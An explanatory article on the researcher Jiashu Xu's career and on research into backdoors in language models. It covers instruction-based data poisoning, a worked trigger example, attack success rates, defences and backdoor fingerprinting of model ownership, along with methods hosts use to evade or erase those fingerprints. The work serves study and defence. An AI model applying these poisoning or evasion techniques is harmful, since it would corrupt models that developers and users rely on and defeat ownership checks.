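# Jiashu Xu: career and research on language-model backdoors

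## Who is Jiashu Xu, and how did the career lead from USC to NVIDIA?

Jiashu Xu (徐家澍) is a machine learning research scientist at the American chip company NVIDIA. Xu's best-known papers are about the security of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. In *Instructions as Backdoors* (2024), Xu, Mingyu Derek Ma, Fei Wang, Chaowei Xiao and Muhao Chen showed that an attacker can give such a model hidden behaviour through the written instructions in its training data. The attack needed only about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of malicious instructions.

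A companion paper, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, used the same effect for a benign purpose. A model's publisher trains the model to give a fixed reply to a secret input, and can later recognise copies by checking for that reply. Xu wrote the paper with Wang, Ma, Pang Wei Koh, Xiao and Chen. Both papers appeared in 2024 at NAACL, a major conference on language technology, where the fingerprinting paper was selected for an oral presentation.

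Researchers call hidden behaviour of this kind a backdoor. *Publications*, the list on Xu's website, includes 23 works from 2021 to 2025, and only five of them deal with backdoors, counting the fingerprinting paper. The others include studies of robot-assisted surgery, emotion recognition and 3D scene generation. Other researchers publish under the name Jiashu Xu, so the list is the safest guide to which papers are by this one.

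### USC and Muhao Chen's lab

Xu double-majored in applied mathematics and computer science at the University of Southern California (USC) in Los Angeles. Xu's homepage gives no dates for the degree. LUKA Lab, the research group Xu joined at USC, lists Xu as a former member who was a computer science undergraduate and held a CURVE Fellowship, a USC award for undergraduate research, in 2021–2022. Seven of the 23 works date from 2021 or 2022, which is a lot for that stage of a career. Xu is not listed first on any of them, which is normal for a student helping on other people's projects.

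LUKA stands for Language Understanding and Knowledge Acquisition. Muhao Chen, who heads the lab, earned a bachelor's degree at Fudan University in 2014 and a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles in 2019. After a year as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, Chen joined the USC faculty and started the group. Chen has since moved to the University of California, Davis. According to UC Davis' *New Assistant Professor Aims to Make AI Safe and Secure*, the lab was to continue at both universities until its student researchers graduated or transferred, which helps explain why Xu's coauthors on papers with Chen do not all come from one campus.

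According to UC Davis, Chen researches machine learning for language that is robust and needs little supervision, as well as the accountability and security of large language models. Xu has worked on both. "Little supervision" means training a model with few human-labelled examples, which matters most in fields such as medicine, where only experts can write the labels and, as Chen put it, "data and knowledge in these domains are very expensive". The first paper on the list with Xu as first author, published in 2023 with Ma and Chen as co-authors, is about extracting relations from biomedical text when labelled examples are scarce.

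The security research grew out of the lab's older interest in robustness. In the Cognitive Computation Group's *Interview with Muhao Chen (CCG 2019-2020)* (2025), Chen said that the lab had focused on robustness since its founding and had recently become very interested in the safety of large language models, including how to protect them from threats when they operate in complex environments. A robust model keeps working when its inputs differ from its training data. A backdoor is a robustness failure that someone has deliberately created, so the two subjects are closely related.

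### Harvard, and two spells in industry

After USC, Xu went to Harvard for a master's in computer science and worked there with Himabindu (Hima) Lakkaraju, an assistant professor whom Schmidt Sciences chose as an early-career fellow in 2023. The foundation's profile, *Hima Lakkaraju*, describes Lakkaraju's field as trustworthy machine learning, which covers making models interpretable, fair, private and robust. This is close to Xu's stated interests. Lakkaraju did not co-author any of the 23 works, so it is hard to say what the two did together or how much it shaped the later papers.

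Harvard Griffin GSAS, the university's graduate school of arts and sciences, published a short graduation questionnaire that Xu probably answered. The respondent was a master's student whose LinkedIn name is "jiashu-xu" and who was leaving for a job outside academia in California, where NVIDIA has its headquarters. The student named no employer or paper and gave the degree as "CSE", whereas Xu's homepage lists computer science, so the identification is not certain. The student advised others to approach faculty members, who "will be willing to help you".

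Xu also mentions, again without dates, a research internship on large language models with Amazon's science team and a student collaboration with Microsoft Research on synthetic data. Synthetic data consists of computer-generated training examples, which spare researchers from collecting and labelling real ones. This topic seems to have mattered more to Xu's later work. Papers on generating images to train other vision systems appear throughout Xu's list from 2022 onwards, and the models Xu later helped to build at NVIDIA produce artificial video for a similar purpose.

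### A collaboration that outlasted USC

Chen co-authored seven works on Xu's list. Six of them, including all five backdoor papers, appeared in 2023 or later, after the fellowship at USC had ended. The research Xu is known for was therefore published when Xu was no longer an undergraduate in the lab, and the two continued to collaborate after Xu began publishing with NVIDIA.

Xu's role in the backdoor research changed over time. In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, and Xu is first author on the two NAACL papers of 2024. Other people led the three other backdoor papers. Terry Tong, an undergraduate in Chen's group, led a study of backdoors spread over several turns of a conversation. Qin Liu, a doctoral student in the group, led a survey of the field, and Wenjie Mo led a paper on defence. By 2025 Xu was one contributor to research that others in the group were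 continuing.

The other senior researcher who recurs is Chaowei Xiao, who specializes in machine-learning security and appears on four of the five papers. Xiao was an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison for two years and now holds the same rank at Johns Hopkins University. Xiao is also a faculty researcher at NVIDIA, which employs Xu too. It is unknown whether their collaboration had anything to do with Xu's appointment.

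### NVIDIA and "Reliable AI"

Xu has not published a starting date for the NVIDIA post. The earliest NVIDIA projects on the list are from 2024. One of them, GenUSD, turns a written description into a 3D scene, and Xu and colleagues presented it that year at SIGGRAPH, the main conference on computer graphics. In 2025, five of the seven new entries were NVIDIA projects. Four of those came from the team behind Cosmos, a family of models that predict how a physical scene will develop. Developers use Cosmos to train robots and vehicles in simulation. LUKA Lab listed Xu as a research scientist at NVIDIA by June 2025, and Xu gave the same post on the homepage in January 2026.

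On that homepage, Xu gives "Reliable AI" as a "current" research interest and divides it into three parts. The first is AI safety. The second is training AI to do well when data are scarce, using either synthetic data or indirect supervision, in which a model applies what it learned from a related task with plentiful labels. The third is explaining a model's answers and using those explanations to train models better.

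This list of interests may be out of date. The same page lists the paper *DreamDistribution* as under review for a 2024 conference, but the publication list shows that it appeared at a different conference in 2025. Xu evidently updated the job title but not other parts of the page. The three interests fit the papers up to about 2024 very well, but they fit the NVIDIA years less well, since most of the recent entries are about generating video and 3D objects. "AI safety", the first interest listed, probably doesn't describe Xu's present job.

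The only public sources for Xu's views are that short statement and the papers. All 23 works are collaborations, so a recommendation in one of them, such as the call in *Instructions as Backdoors* for better quality control of crowdsourced instructions, is the shared position of several people.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

One example can explain the few terms that the backdoor papers use. Suppose a company wants software that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It takes a language model already trained on general text and trains it further on a few thousand correctly labeled reviews. This further training on a smaller, chosen set of data is called fine-tuning.

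Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with each task described in words. A training example has three parts: an instruction ("Decide whether this review is positive or negative"), an input (the review) and the right answer. Other examples might ask for a translation or a summary. The method is attractive because a model trained on enough tasks this way can often carry out an instruction for a task it was not trained on.

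The drawback is that somebody has to write all those examples, and developers often rely on many outside contributors. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey by Qin Liu, Xu and colleagues, points to this dependence on data that developers do not fully control. A dishonest contributor can tamper with the examples so that the trained model misbehaves, which is called data poisoning.

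Suppose the contributor adds an odd phrase, "under the amber lamp", to a hundred reviews and labels them all positive, including the scathing ones. During training, the model learns to associate both praise and the phrase with "positive", and the phrase has that label every time it appears in the training data. When a review's content and the phrase point to different labels, the model can follow the phrase. It now has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, in this case the phrase. A film studio that knew about it could add those four words to a hostile review and have the software count it as praise.

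A trigger can be a phrase inside the review, a style of writing or, in the attack that Xu and colleagues studied, the instruction itself. In that attack, the contributor can leave the reviews and their labels unchanged and attach an unusual instruction to positive reviews, so that the model learns to associate that instruction with the answer "positive". The labels are all correct, so checking them does not reveal the attack.

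Two measurements show how well such an attack has worked. Attack success rate (ASR) concerns inputs whose right answer is not the one the attacker wants. The tester adds the trigger to them and counts how many the model labels with the attacker's answer. If 200 negative reviews carry the trigger and the model labels 190 of them positive, then

ASR = 190 / 200 = 95%.

The count excludes positive reviews because even a harmless model would label most of them positive, so including them would make that model look half-corrupted.

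Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attacker wants this to stay high, because a model that had become bad at its job would attract attention. Here are three imaginary models, each with a test on 200 positive and 200 negative reviews:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never poisoned | 95% | 5% |
| Backdoored | 94% | 95% |
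| Answers "positive" to everything | 50% | 100% |

The last row shows why an ASR means little by itself. That model has a perfect ASR but is useless, and its owner would notice within minutes. The first row is the baseline. Even a model without a backdoor gets some negative reviews wrong, so an ASR of a few per cent is just ordinary error. The middle row is the dangerous case, because its clean accuracy is within a point of the baseline. A company that tested this model on normal reviews would have no reason to suspect it unless it happened to try the right phrase. On the four datasets that Xu, Ma and colleagues attacked, the ASR exceeded 90%.

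## What did Xu and colleagues find about backdoors in instructions, and what defends against them?

Before 2023, most research on language-model backdoors dealt with the examples in the training data. Instruction tuning let attackers hide a trigger in the instructions too. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, posted in May 2023, Xu and colleagues tried to measure how dangerous that was.

Xu and colleagues hypothesized that a model trained to follow instructions may come to depend too much on how they are worded. It can then learn to answer "positive" whenever an instruction has one particular wording, even if every label in its training data was correct and the instruction described the task sensibly. The pattern shows up only across many examples, so someone who checks them one at a time is unlikely to notice it.

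### What the attack achieved

Xu and colleagues used four datasets, which required a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, forum posts as hateful or not hateful, tweets by one of four emotions, and questions by one of six types. They changed the instruction on about 1% of the training examples, or 32 to 77 per dataset, and then fine-tuned three families of models on the result: FLAN-T5 from Google, LLaMA2 from Meta and GPT-2 from OpenAI. The largest model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All three families are now old, so the findings are about models in use in 2023.

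For comparison, they ran five existing attacks that alter the examples and leave the instructions alone. Here are the FLAN-T5 results for the strongest attack of each type, judged by its mean ASR over the four datasets:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, instruction attack | ASR, attack on examples | ASR, instruction attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 95.6% | 95.6% | 53.8% | 99.3% |
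| Hate speech | 92.1% | 92.3% | 71.0% | 94.5% |
| Tweet emotion | 84.5% | 85.1% | 45.5% | 88.5% |
| Question type | 97.2% | 97.0% | 13.6% | 99.1% |
| Mean | 92.3% | 92.5% | 46.0% | 95.4% |

The instruction attack was about twice as successful as the older attack it was compared with, and it barely reduced accuracy on clean inputs. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older attacks, because another of them did much better on the question-type dataset. However, an attacker who picked the best of the five older attacks for each dataset would still average only about 57% success, far below the instruction attack.

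The paper overstates some of its results. The abstract gives an ASR of over 90% across the four datasets, but the best result on tweet emotion was 88.5%. Xu and colleagues also write that all their types of instruction attack consistently beat attacks on the examples, but one type, which swaps a single word of the instruction for a synonym, had a mean ASR of only 12.4%. The five attacks that replaced the whole instruction did work, with mean ASRs between 65.6% and 95.4%.

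The hate-speech figure also lacks a baseline, because the paper doesn't report an ASR for an unpoisoned model. Three of the weakest attacks all scored about 35% on that dataset, which is probably the rate at which a normal model makes that mistake. If so, the attack raised the error rate from roughly 35% to 94.5%, which is still very bad but a smaller increase than one from near zero.

### Transfer, model size and further training

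The same poisoned instruction can work for several tasks. Xu and colleagues used the one they had made for film reviews to poison the other three datasets, where it made little sense. On all three, it had a higher attack success rate than any of the attacks on examples.

They also poisoned a model on one dataset and tested it on 15 others that it had not been trained on, covering six kinds of task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The model often gave its old target answer on these too, so a backdoor towards "yes" on film reviews could produce a false "yes" to a question about logic. Xu and colleagues call these datasets "generative", but most are multiple-choice or labelling tasks. The test shows that the backdoor can spread to new tasks, but it provides little evidence about longer pieces of writing.

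With the same number of poisoned examples, the two largest FLAN-T5 models usually had higher attack success rates than the three smaller ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models follow instructions more readily, including malicious ones. This is plausible, though the experiment doesn't separate it from other effects of size.

The researchers' most practically important claim is that further training does not cure the backdoor. Many companies download a public model and fine-tune it on their own data, so a lasting backdoor could reach all of them. The researchers took a model poisoned on each dataset, trained it further on each of the other three, and report no significant decrease in ASR. In nine of the twelve cases it fell by less than four points, which supports the claim. But the ASR of the film-review backdoor fell from 99.3% to 78.9% after training on hate speech,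 and that of the tweet-emotion backdoor fell from 88.5% to 73.9% after training on film reviews. A backdoor that works three times in four is still a serious problem for those companies, though "usually survives" would have been a fairer summary than "cannot cure".

### From labels to open-ended answers

Xu and colleagues say that their poisoned data consisted of classification tasks and that the effect on open-ended writing needed more study. In a first test of that effect, they trained LLaMA2 to reply with a fixed insult or a meaningless string of characters, which it did in 93% to 96% of cases. However, repeating a memorised string is similar to giving a label.

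Within months, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, trained models to slant their answers on a chosen topic, as if each question about it came with a hidden instruction. Their paper also appeared at NAACL 2024. They targeted Alpaca, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model that had been instruction-tuned on 52,000 examples. With 52 poisoned examples, the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. With 520, the share for OpenAI rose from 6% to 72%, while the quality of answers to general questions hardly changed. Answers about abortion were harder to slant, and the negative share rose only from 10% to 32%. Yan and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen so much text on abortion that a few hundred examples could not outweigh it.

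A small amount of poisoned data can therefore corrupt open-ended output too, but the poisoned answers in this experiment were slanted, whereas all the labels in the instruction attack were correct. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example and threw out the low-rated ones, which removed most of the effect in most of their tests. The filter works because a slanted answer is a poor answer to the question, so it would probably catch much less of the instruction attack's correctly labelled data. A second defence, adding a request for unbiased answers to the prompt, had almost no effect on the slanted opinions.

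### Solved examples as a defence

The standard defences that Xu and colleagues tried were disappointing. ONION, a filter that deletes words that look out of place, lowered the attack success rate of the strongest instruction attack by less than four points on every dataset, as expected when the trigger is a fluent sentence. Retraining the model on random labels to make it forget the backdoor worked better, but made the model worse at its normal task.

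Two other things helped. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The other was to put demonstrations, meaning solved examples of the task, in the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested both on the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, with these ASRs:

| Model | Film reviews | Hate speech | Tweet emotion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without RLHF | 96.5% | 83.3% | 84.4% |
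| Without RLHF, with demonstrations | 48.6% | 64.3% | 33.6% |
| With RLHF | 76.3% | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| With RLHF and demonstrations | 42.2% | 28.5% | 10.4% |

Meta had applied RLHF before the researchers poisoned the model, so the drop from 96.5% to 76.3% in the RLHF rows shows that such a model is harder to poison. It doesn't show whether RLHF would remove an existing backdoor. On film reviews, the demonstrations had a larger effect than RLHF, roughly halving the ASR even without it. Users of a finished model can also add demonstrations themselves.

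Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, turned this observation into a method, and the finished paper appeared in 2025. They had in mind a developer who builds a product on somebody else's model and can send it text but cannot inspect or retrain it. The best version of the method works like this:

1. The developer collects a small pool of examples for the task and makes sure that the labels are right. An example may happen to contain a trigger, since nobody could check for every possible one.
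2. A language model (ChatGPT in the experiments) writes a short explanation of why each label is correct.
3. When a query arrives, the developer's software picks some of these explained examples at random, up to five for each possible answer, and shuffles them.
4. The software puts the examples in front of the query, sends everything to the model and returns the answer to the user.

The trigger stays in the query. The examples show the model how to judge an input by its content, which is meant to outweigh the backdoor.

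How well the defense works depends a lot on the task. Mo and colleagues first tested it against four attacks on the examples, using a small LLaMA2 model after poisoning 10% of its training data. On question types, it at best cut ASR from 100% to 0.2%. On film reviews, it cut one attack's ASR only from 99.0% to 52.9%, while translating the review into Chinese and back did slightly better, at 50.0%. The simpler version, with random examples and no explanations, was usually somewhat weaker. Choosing examples that resembled the query did not reliably work better than choosing them at random.

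The method also lowered clean accuracy by between five and nine points when classifying tweet emotion and question types, though accuracy held up on film reviews. Even a product that has probably never had a backdoor would be subject to this drop on every query. It would also pay for longer prompts, since a task with six possible answers needs 30 examples in front of each question.

The defence looked even better against poisoned instructions when it used one example for each possible answer. The ASR of the strongest instruction attack fell from 95.5% to 0.2% on question types and from 84% to 10% on tweet emotion. On film reviews, however, the attack had an ASR of only 21% before any defence, compared with 99.3% in the original paper, even though Mo and colleagues poisoned the same share of the data and chose their model to match the earlier work. The reason is unclear, but the attack may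 depend more on the details of a training run than the original results suggest.

The developer also has to know what the task is for the method to work well. On the newer Llama 3, film-review examples cut the ASR of the instruction attack from 100% to 3.2%, but examples from 28 other tasks cut it only to 56.1%. The method was weak on open-ended answers. When Mo and colleagues tried it on a model with the slanted-opinion backdoor, the share of negative answers about Joe Biden fell from 48.6% to 35.5% at best, compared with about 1% for a clean model.

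Mo and colleagues also tested a simpler defense that deserves more attention than it gets in their paper. They asked Llama 3, without giving it any examples, to check its first answer and correct it if necessary. On film reviews, this cut the ASR of the instruction attack from 100% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by about one point. Other attacks still succeeded between 23% and 38% of the time.

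Chatbots need a different defence, because their answers are open-ended and a trigger can be spread over several messages. In *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2024) subtracted the log probabilities that an earlier layer of the model gave to each word from those of the final layer, which made words the earlier layer already favoured less likely. The adjustment was strongest at the start of a reply and then faded. It reduced the ASR to about 20% or lower in most cases, and to 0.35% at best, but made the answers slightly worse.

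### Newer evidence on poisoning

In *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024), Xu and the rest of the group described research on the threat as "still at a preliminary stage". They complained, among other things, that researchers usually tested defences on a single dataset with an arbitrary share of poisoned data. They wanted tests at the scale of the web, where an attacker could control only a tiny fraction of the text.

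In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere reported an experiment much closer to that scale, although it tested attacks and not defences. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant it, while 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

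The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues had studied. Here the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Souly and colleagues found that increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the ASR for a given number of poisoned examples. If instruction attacks behave the same way, the "1%" in the 2023 experiments is a misleading measure of how hard the attack is, and the count of 32 to 77 poisoned examples is more useful. A dishonest contributor to a large public dataset could easily supply that many.

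Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor that switched a model's language from English to German slowly weakened as they kept training the model on clean data. They did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive the full safety training given to commercial models. In its own account of the work, Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. Anthropic considers getting that text into the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need.

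The defender's advantage depends on inspection, which was still unreliable in 2026. According to *BackFlush* (2026), most detectors assume that the trigger is narrow and explicit, such as a hateful word, and many need repeated fine-tuning or an exhaustive search for triggers. One existing detector looks for suspiciously confident answers, but it becomes impractical when there are very many possible triggers. *BackFlush* presents a competing detector, so its assessment of the others is not neutral. Still, the criticism about narrow triggers fits the instruction attack well, because that attack uses a sensible-looking sentence as its trigger.

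Removing a backdoor seems to be easier than finding it. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, report that earlier methods do not work consistently across models and attacks, and propose one that needs no retraining. They compare a model's internal activity with and without the trigger, find the direction in which the two differ, and edit the model's weights so that they no longer contribute anything in that direction. A crude version of this edit also made the model more likely to help with harmful requests, because the backdoor shared some of its directions with the model's refusals. The final version, which protects those directions, had the lowest mean ASR of the defences they compared, and 0% on attacks that insert malicious code.

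But Kim and colleagues' method requires a known trigger. They expect other tools to supply it, and some recent detectors are designed to recover triggers from a finished model. A company that has downloaded a model with a backdoor tied to an ordinary-sounding instruction would have to find that instruction before it could use the method to remove the backdoor.

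## Can a backdoor prove who owns a language model?

Training a language model from scratch is expensive. Meta needed 2,048 high-end chips and 23 days to train the first LLaMA. Many developers still publish their models' weights, or parameters, under licences that may, for example, forbid commercial use. Anyone can then download the model, fine-tune it, ignore the licence and call the result their own. In 2024 a student group at Stanford released Llama3-V, which was derived from the Chinese model MiniCPM, without crediting the original. The group withdrew Llama3-V after outsiders probed its answers.

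In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), Xu, Wang and colleagues proposed that publishers use a backdoor to mark a model as theirs. Instruction backdoors usually survive further training, which is bad for the victim of an attack but useful in a mark of ownership. The method works well against someone who only fine-tunes a copy, but badly against someone who offers the copy through an API (an interface that takes in text and returns the model's reply) and tries to hide where it came from.

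### Why not a watermark, or a comparison of weights?

A watermark marks a model's output. Some watermarks make a model slightly favour certain words, so that a detector can recognise machine-written text. Others mark the answers of a paid service, so that its owner can tell whether a competitor has trained a model on them. A model fingerprint marks the model itself, to show whether someone built another model by fine-tuning it. Researchers use these terms differently. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call any planted mark a watermark and keep "fingerprint" for features that a model has anyway. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, puts planted marks under fingerprinting, as Xu and colleagues do.

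A publisher who has the suspect model's weights could also measure how far they are from the original model's weights. Xu and colleagues tried this with LLaMA2 7B and 14 other models of the same size and architecture. The three unrelated models were at average distances of 115 to 145. Seven of the 11 descendants were below 10, and three were between 83 and 93. The last descendant, a mathematics model called Llemma, was at 189, farther than any unrelated model.

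No cut-off sorts all 14 models correctly, and the researchers call direct comparison of weights infeasible. That is too strong for this evidence, since a cut-off of 100 would misjudge only Llemma. Their better objection is that a thief who offers the model only through an API never reveals its weights.

### Planting the mark and checking for it

Xu and colleagues set six requirements for a fingerprint. It should not affect the model's performance (harmlessness), should work before release (effectiveness), should survive fine-tuning on data the publisher has never seen (persistence) and should need few resources to add (efficiency). It should also not respond to prompts that merely resemble a key, and should work across different fine-tuning methods (robustness). Finally, it should not let publishers claim models that are not theirs (reliability).

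The basic method is short:

1. The publisher makes up ten secret keys. Each is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten have the same fixed reply, the Japanese word for hedgehog.
2. For each key, the publisher adds five ordinary instruction examples, which keep the model from collapsing into nonsense. That makes 10 + (10 × 5) = 60 training examples.
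3. The publisher fine-tunes the model on them and releases it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the training took less than a minute on one chip.
4. On meeting a suspicious model later, the publisher sends it the ten keys and counts the hedgehogs.

The result is the fingerprint success rate (FSR):

FSR = (1/n) × Σ 1[M(xᵢ) = y]

In this formula, n is the number of keys, xᵢ is the i-th key, M(xᵢ) is the model's reply to it, and y is the fixed reply. The term in the sum is 1 if the replies match and 0 otherwise, so a model that answers "hedgehog" to nine keys out of ten has an FSR of 90%. The researchers normally required an FSR of 100% before a publisher could claim a model.

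There are two main variants. In full fine-tuning, the publisher updates all the model's weights and can later check a suspect model through its API. In the adapter variant, the publisher updates only the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and trains a small add-on (the adapter) that it keeps secret. Checking a suspect model then requires access to its weights, because the publisher has to run the suspect's embedding table with the secret adapter and the original version of the rest of the model.

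It also makes the adapter variant very durable, because changes the thief makes outside the embedding table don't affect the check. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that uses relatively little compute, normally doesn't change that table, so the check gives the same result before and after LoRA.

### What survived fine-tuning

Xu and colleagues put fingerprints into 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They then played the thief, fine-tuning ten of the models on each of five instruction datasets and the eleventh, Vicuna, on a set of conversations. This gave 51 descendants, with these fingerprint success rates:

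| Key and training method | Ten models | mT5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rare token "cf", full fine-tuning | 0% | 6% |
| "FINGERPRINT" alone, full fine-tuning | 32–40% | 38% |
| "FINGERPRINT" alone, adapter | 68–78% | 52% |
| Secret plus "FINGERPRINT", full fine-tuning | 32–44% | 78% |
| Secret plus "FINGERPRINT", adapter | 100% | 100% |

The adapter variant kept a perfect score on every descendant, but full fine-tuning did not. On the ten models fingerprinted with full fine-tuning, the secret text added only a few points to the score achieved with the single word "FINGERPRINT". Full fine-tuning also made the models noticeably worse at standard tests. This was a serious problem for the method because full fine-tuning is the variant that a publisher can check through an API.

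The researchers fixed most of this with two changes. They rewrote the key as a dialogue in which a user asks an assistant to decrypt the secret message, and they trained the model to predict only the reply, not the key, which is mostly random noise. They tested this version on four models, each fine-tuned separately on three datasets. The FSR was 100% for 11 of the 12 descendants. It was 75% for the other, a version of Amber, so a publisher could not have claimed that model under the 100% rule. Because API users often cannot switch off the randomness in a model's replies, the researchers repeated the test with random sampling, and the average FSR stayed between 87.5% and 100%. On 24 standard tasks, the adapter made almost no difference to performance, and the improved full fine-tuning raised it slightly.

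### False alarms and false claims

The dialogue version never gave the secret reply to an ordinary prompt, but sometimes gave it to prompts that resembled a key and contained a different secret. The rate was 35.7% for one descendant of LLaMA2 13B, 19.6% for one of LLaMA2 7B and below 1% for the other ten. Xu and colleagues argue that a thief is still unlikely to guess a random secret. But if a third of similar prompts work, a thief who knows the published template doesn't need the exact secret to find out the reply. The adapter variant is safer in this respect, since similar prompts had no effect without the secret adapter and triggered the reply 9.2% of the time with it.

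False ownership claims are harder to rule out. In another experiment, the researchers put three fingerprints into LLaMA2 7B one after another, and all three still worked after fine-tuning. They compare this to the MIT License, which lets people relicense software as long as they keep the original notice. But if anyone can add a fingerprint to a finished model, a fraudster can fingerprint somebody else's model and claim to have made it.

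Xu and colleagues propose that publishers register their keys and adapters with a trusted third party when they release a model. The third party would also reject keys so generic that any model might respond to them. They admit that setting up a fair registry may be harder than the technical check, and that a leaked adapter would help a thief search for the keys.

### When the thief fights back

A copied model can be merged with other models as well as fine-tuned. Merging combines the models' weights, and so their skills, with little computation. *CTCC* (2025), which proposes a rival fingerprint, reports that Xu and colleagues' method held up fairly well under one family of merging methods but failed under another, called TIES. Newer fingerprints also have limits. The one in *FPEdit* (2025) still had an FSR of at least 99% when the fingerprinted model made up 80% of the mixture, but only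 58% at a 70% share. The one in *ForgetMark* (2026) resists merging but fades as the thief keeps fine-tuning.

A host can also screen incoming text and refuse anything that looks odd. A simple filter uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. According to *FPEdit*, garbled keys are highly susceptible to such filters. The original method uses keys of this kind. Other researchers have tried to erase the fingerprints altogether. *MEraser* (2025), which presents one such method, finds that every backdoor fingerprint it examined trades some stealth for reliable checking, or the reverse.

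The most damaging test so far is by Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* They assumed a host who has the weights, knows how the fingerprinting scheme works but not the secrets, and wants to fail the ownership check while keeping paying customers happy. The host could evade eight of the ten schemes completely, one 94% of the time and another 65%. Instructional Fingerprinting was among the eight. The host could hide every secret reply while losing less than 5% of the model's performance on four benchmarks, even when the check accepted the secret word anywhere in the answer.

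Nasery and colleagues sorted the weaknesses into four types, and Instructional Fingerprinting was the only scheme with all four. Its queries look unnatural. Its check depends on the model repeating a memorised reply word for word. The model gives that reply a suspiciously high probability. The keys are also so similar that a host who learns about one learns about the others.

The researchers tested only chatbots with roughly one to eight billion parameters and marks that an owner can check through an API, so they did not test the adapter variant. For Instructional Fingerprinting, the host interfered with the model's replies but did not remove the mark from its weights, so a court that obtained the weights could run the secret keys itself and might still find the mark.

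### The defenders' replies

One defense is to plant many more fingerprints, because an owner who proves a claim in public has to show at least one key and its reply, and every other thief can then block that key. Perinucleus, an earlier scheme by Nasery and others, uses normal questions as keys and sensible but unlikely answers as replies. A model can hold thousands of these fingerprints, and Nasery and colleagues examined one with 4,096. Having more fingerprints helps when keys leak but not against a hostile host, since Perinucleus was among the eight schemes that they evaded completely. Some of its secret replies also turned up unusually often in the model's ordinary output, which gives the host a clue.

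*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) also uses keys meant to look natural, which mix languages within a sentence. The check still requires a fixed reply at the start of the answer. The threat model covers fine-tuning, compression and input filters, but not a host tampering with the answers, which is how Nasery and colleagues beat the original method.

*iSeal*, a paper by Xiong, Wu and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, does consider such a host. Mingyu Derek Ma, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. In their scheme, a registration authority gives the owner a secret key for an encoder, a separate program that scrambles text. The owner trains the model to unscramble the text. In a dispute, a judge sends scrambled text to the suspect's API and accepts a reply that is similar enough to the original text. An error-correcting code helps recover replies that the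 host has partly altered.

Xiong and colleagues report an FSR of 100% on 12 models against more than ten attacks, some of which reduced older methods to 0%. A thief cannot learn the encoder's key from the model's weights, because the encoder is not part of the model. But the scheme relies on an honest authority and an honest judge, so it needs a trusted third party, and the 2024 paper expressed the hope that later work could do without one. Scrambled text also goes against Nasery and colleagues' first recommendation, that a fingerprint query should look like an ordinary user's question.

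A third approach gives up the fixed reply. In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen and colleagues train a model to put a watermark in its answers on one subject or in one language, such as French. At each step, a secret rule puts a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green" list, and the model learns to favour green tokens. The owner collects answers from the suspect and calculates

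z = (G − γL) / √(γ(1 − γ)L)

where L is the number of tokens and G is how many of them are green. With γ = 0.25 and 400 tokens, an unmarked model should produce about 100 green tokens. If the suspect produces 150, z is about 5.8, which is very unlikely to be chance. Even if the signal in each answer is weak, the owner can add up the evidence over many queries.

The scheme that Nasery and colleagues could evade only 65% of the time was a watermark of this kind, from the same group, and they called it a promising direction. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the French version on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*. Accuracy on French benchmark questions fell only from 64% to 61%, but the average score from an AI judge on 500 creative-writing tasks fell from 7.76 to 3.73, so honest French-speaking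 users would get much worse text. Weakening the watermark improved the writing but made the mark harder to detect. Hwang and colleagues had more success when they favoured only green tokens that the model already scored nearly as high as its first choice.

### Marks that nobody has to plant

An owner can also look for features that a model has without any special training. This does not reduce the model's performance and works for models that are already public, whereas a publisher has to plant a backdoor before release. Shao and colleagues, who have built a benchmark of 149 models for comparing such methods, say that outsiders exposed the copy of MiniCPM this way. Methods that examine weights are effective, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), but they cannot be used when the suspect model is available only through an API.

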